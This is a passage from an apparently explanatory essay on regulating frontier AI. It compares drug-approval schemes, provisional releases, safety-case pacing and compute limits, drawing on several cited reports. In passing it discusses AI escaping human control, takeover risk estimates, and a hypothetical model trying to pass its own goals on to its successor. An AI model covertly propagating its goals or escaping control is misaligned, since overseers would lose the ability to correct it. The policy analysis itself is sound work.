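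1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It describes the model, its expected abilities and the security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
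4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

Developers already build models in much the same sequence of stages, and only a few companies can afford to train the largest ones, so a regulator would have few cases to handle. Approval would also force companies to share information that the public lacks. US commercial aviation is an encouraging precedent, with only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication and more than ten million flights a year.

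Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. A pill has a fixed chemical composition, but the regulated product is hard to define when a developer keeps updating a model and customers connect it to their own tools. Regulators often cannot attach probabilities to the possible harms or even list them all. Harm can spread from one user to many others, and responsibility is divided among the companies that train, adapt and deploy a model.

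*Certified Safe* concedes some of this. Its five main challenges include writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments for them and stopping companies from using an unapproved model internally. It recommends starting with better tests. Carpenter and Ezell likewise think that regulators can learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from improvements in testing, so the disagreement is partly about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar issue with OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. It criticises the proposal for listing obligations that really have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, an auditor can do little until there is a standard to audit against.

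A provisional release avoids some of these difficulties because the judge only has to certify that a particular version may go to a limited number of customers for a limited time, not that the model is safe in general. An update that substantially changes the model would need a new record. But a time limit does not protect against unforeseen harms if the first instance could be irreversible.

### Should the pace depend on safety cases?

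"Pacing" has become a popular word for slowing AI development without stopping it, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. One version relies on safety cases, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei's similar plan would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

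The AI Futures Project thinks safety-case-based pacing is the wrong approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes two main objections. First, deploying a dangerous model is only one of the dangers. Thieves could steal a company's research ideas and use them elsewhere, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Blocking a model may also come too late if development continues at full speed until that point. Second, nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

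Larsen and Dean propose limits on research computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. An auditor can measure computing power far more easily than risk. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. A regulator could then require it to move much of the research share to serving customers and safety work.

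It is still hard to tell safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, proposes requiring companies to publish the results of the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of the work and give the benefits to its competitors.

The same August article contains some of the best replies to Westover. A fixed limit gains most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A limit on computing power also gives a company no reason to choose a safer design. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, slowing down helps a little, but the company should stop using that model until it has a remedy. A safety case can require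 the company to stop. The AI Futures Project considered outside risk assessment, done well, the ideal form of regulation, but doubted whether institutions could do it well. A poor version might crowd out simpler rules.

Its worked example is far from ordinary safety regulation. Each company's chance of causing an existential disaster would be limited to about 1% a month. Three companies at that limit for a year and a half would together create a risk of about 42%. The AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high", but it started by assuming a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development went at full speed.

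Amodei's proposal partly answers the complaint about braking too late, because the government could block training and internal use as well as release. The second objection is harder to answer. If nobody can make a convincing case, an honest auditor would refuse permission, which would in effect be a pause. Westover fears that the auditor would grant permission anyway. The FDA's record on drugs gives some support to both sides. It turned down weak applications, but it also approved aducanumab and eteplirsen against the advice of many of its own experts.

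The two approaches also do different jobs. A limit on computing power slows a whole field without showing whether a particular system is fit for customers. A release record shows that, but does not slow the field. In Gan's model, extra safety work achieved much more with a common limit on speed than without one, which is a reason to want both. The AI Futures Project does not consider even its own limit sufficient. It would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, whereas Amodei rejects a pause.

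### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it. More than 100 people had died by the time the FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but the recall ended the danger. No one can recall an AI model this way once its weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can make perfect copies. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, so it should not publish weights during a provisional release. Even a successful study would justify publication only if it had also tested what people can do after they remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights would also make recall impossible, so good security has to be a condition of entry.

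Drugs and AI also differ in who consents to the risk. A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug can read on the label that its benefit is uncertain, and receives both the possible benefit and most of the risk. People who die in a pandemic started with an AI system's help never agreed to the risk and may never have used the system. Drugs can harm bystanders too, as opioids did when people passed them on, but harm to bystanders could be the main danger of AI. For lesser harms, a developer can warn its customers and compensate others. For catastrophes, compensation is not realistic and no individual can consent for everyone else, so a public authority would have to set a limit on absolute risk on their behalf. Requiring a system to be safer than a rival cannot replace that limit, because both systems could still be very dangerous to bystanders.

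The follow-up study needs a comparison group. When the harm stays with the customer, researchers can assign customers or tasks at random, as in the release record, or release a system in some places before others. Neither method works when harm spreads. If an agent in one group writes a program that attacks computers everywhere, the comparison group suffers too, and the study may find no difference between the groups. There is also no comparison group for a pandemic, a loss of control or the effect of a release on the speed of the race, because each would affect the whole world. For those dangers, the judge has to rely on indirect evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards.

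Unlike a drug, an AI model can help develop its successor, and companies use models this way before any customer sees them, so a condition that starts on the day of release can start too late. Starting the record when staff first use the model for real work would solve this. The waiting period is one rule that covers this internal use. In August the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer one, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Companies would then probably release a model to the public before using it to build its successor, the reverse of what happens now. Enforcement would be difficult because someone would have to distinguish capabilities research from testing, monitoring and safety work. Evaluators with employee-like access could do this better than a regulator who sees only reports.

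Finally, the FDA can hold every company that sells in the United States to one standard, but no regulator can do that for AI worldwide. A national rule can cover foreign companies that offer their models to local residents, as the EU's does, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from training a model or publishing its weights abroad, so the last condition works only within a market.

How much this matters depends partly on where rivals get their technology. The AI Futures Project argues that US limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and could steal the methods behind them. Amodei likewise thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement between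 the two countries.
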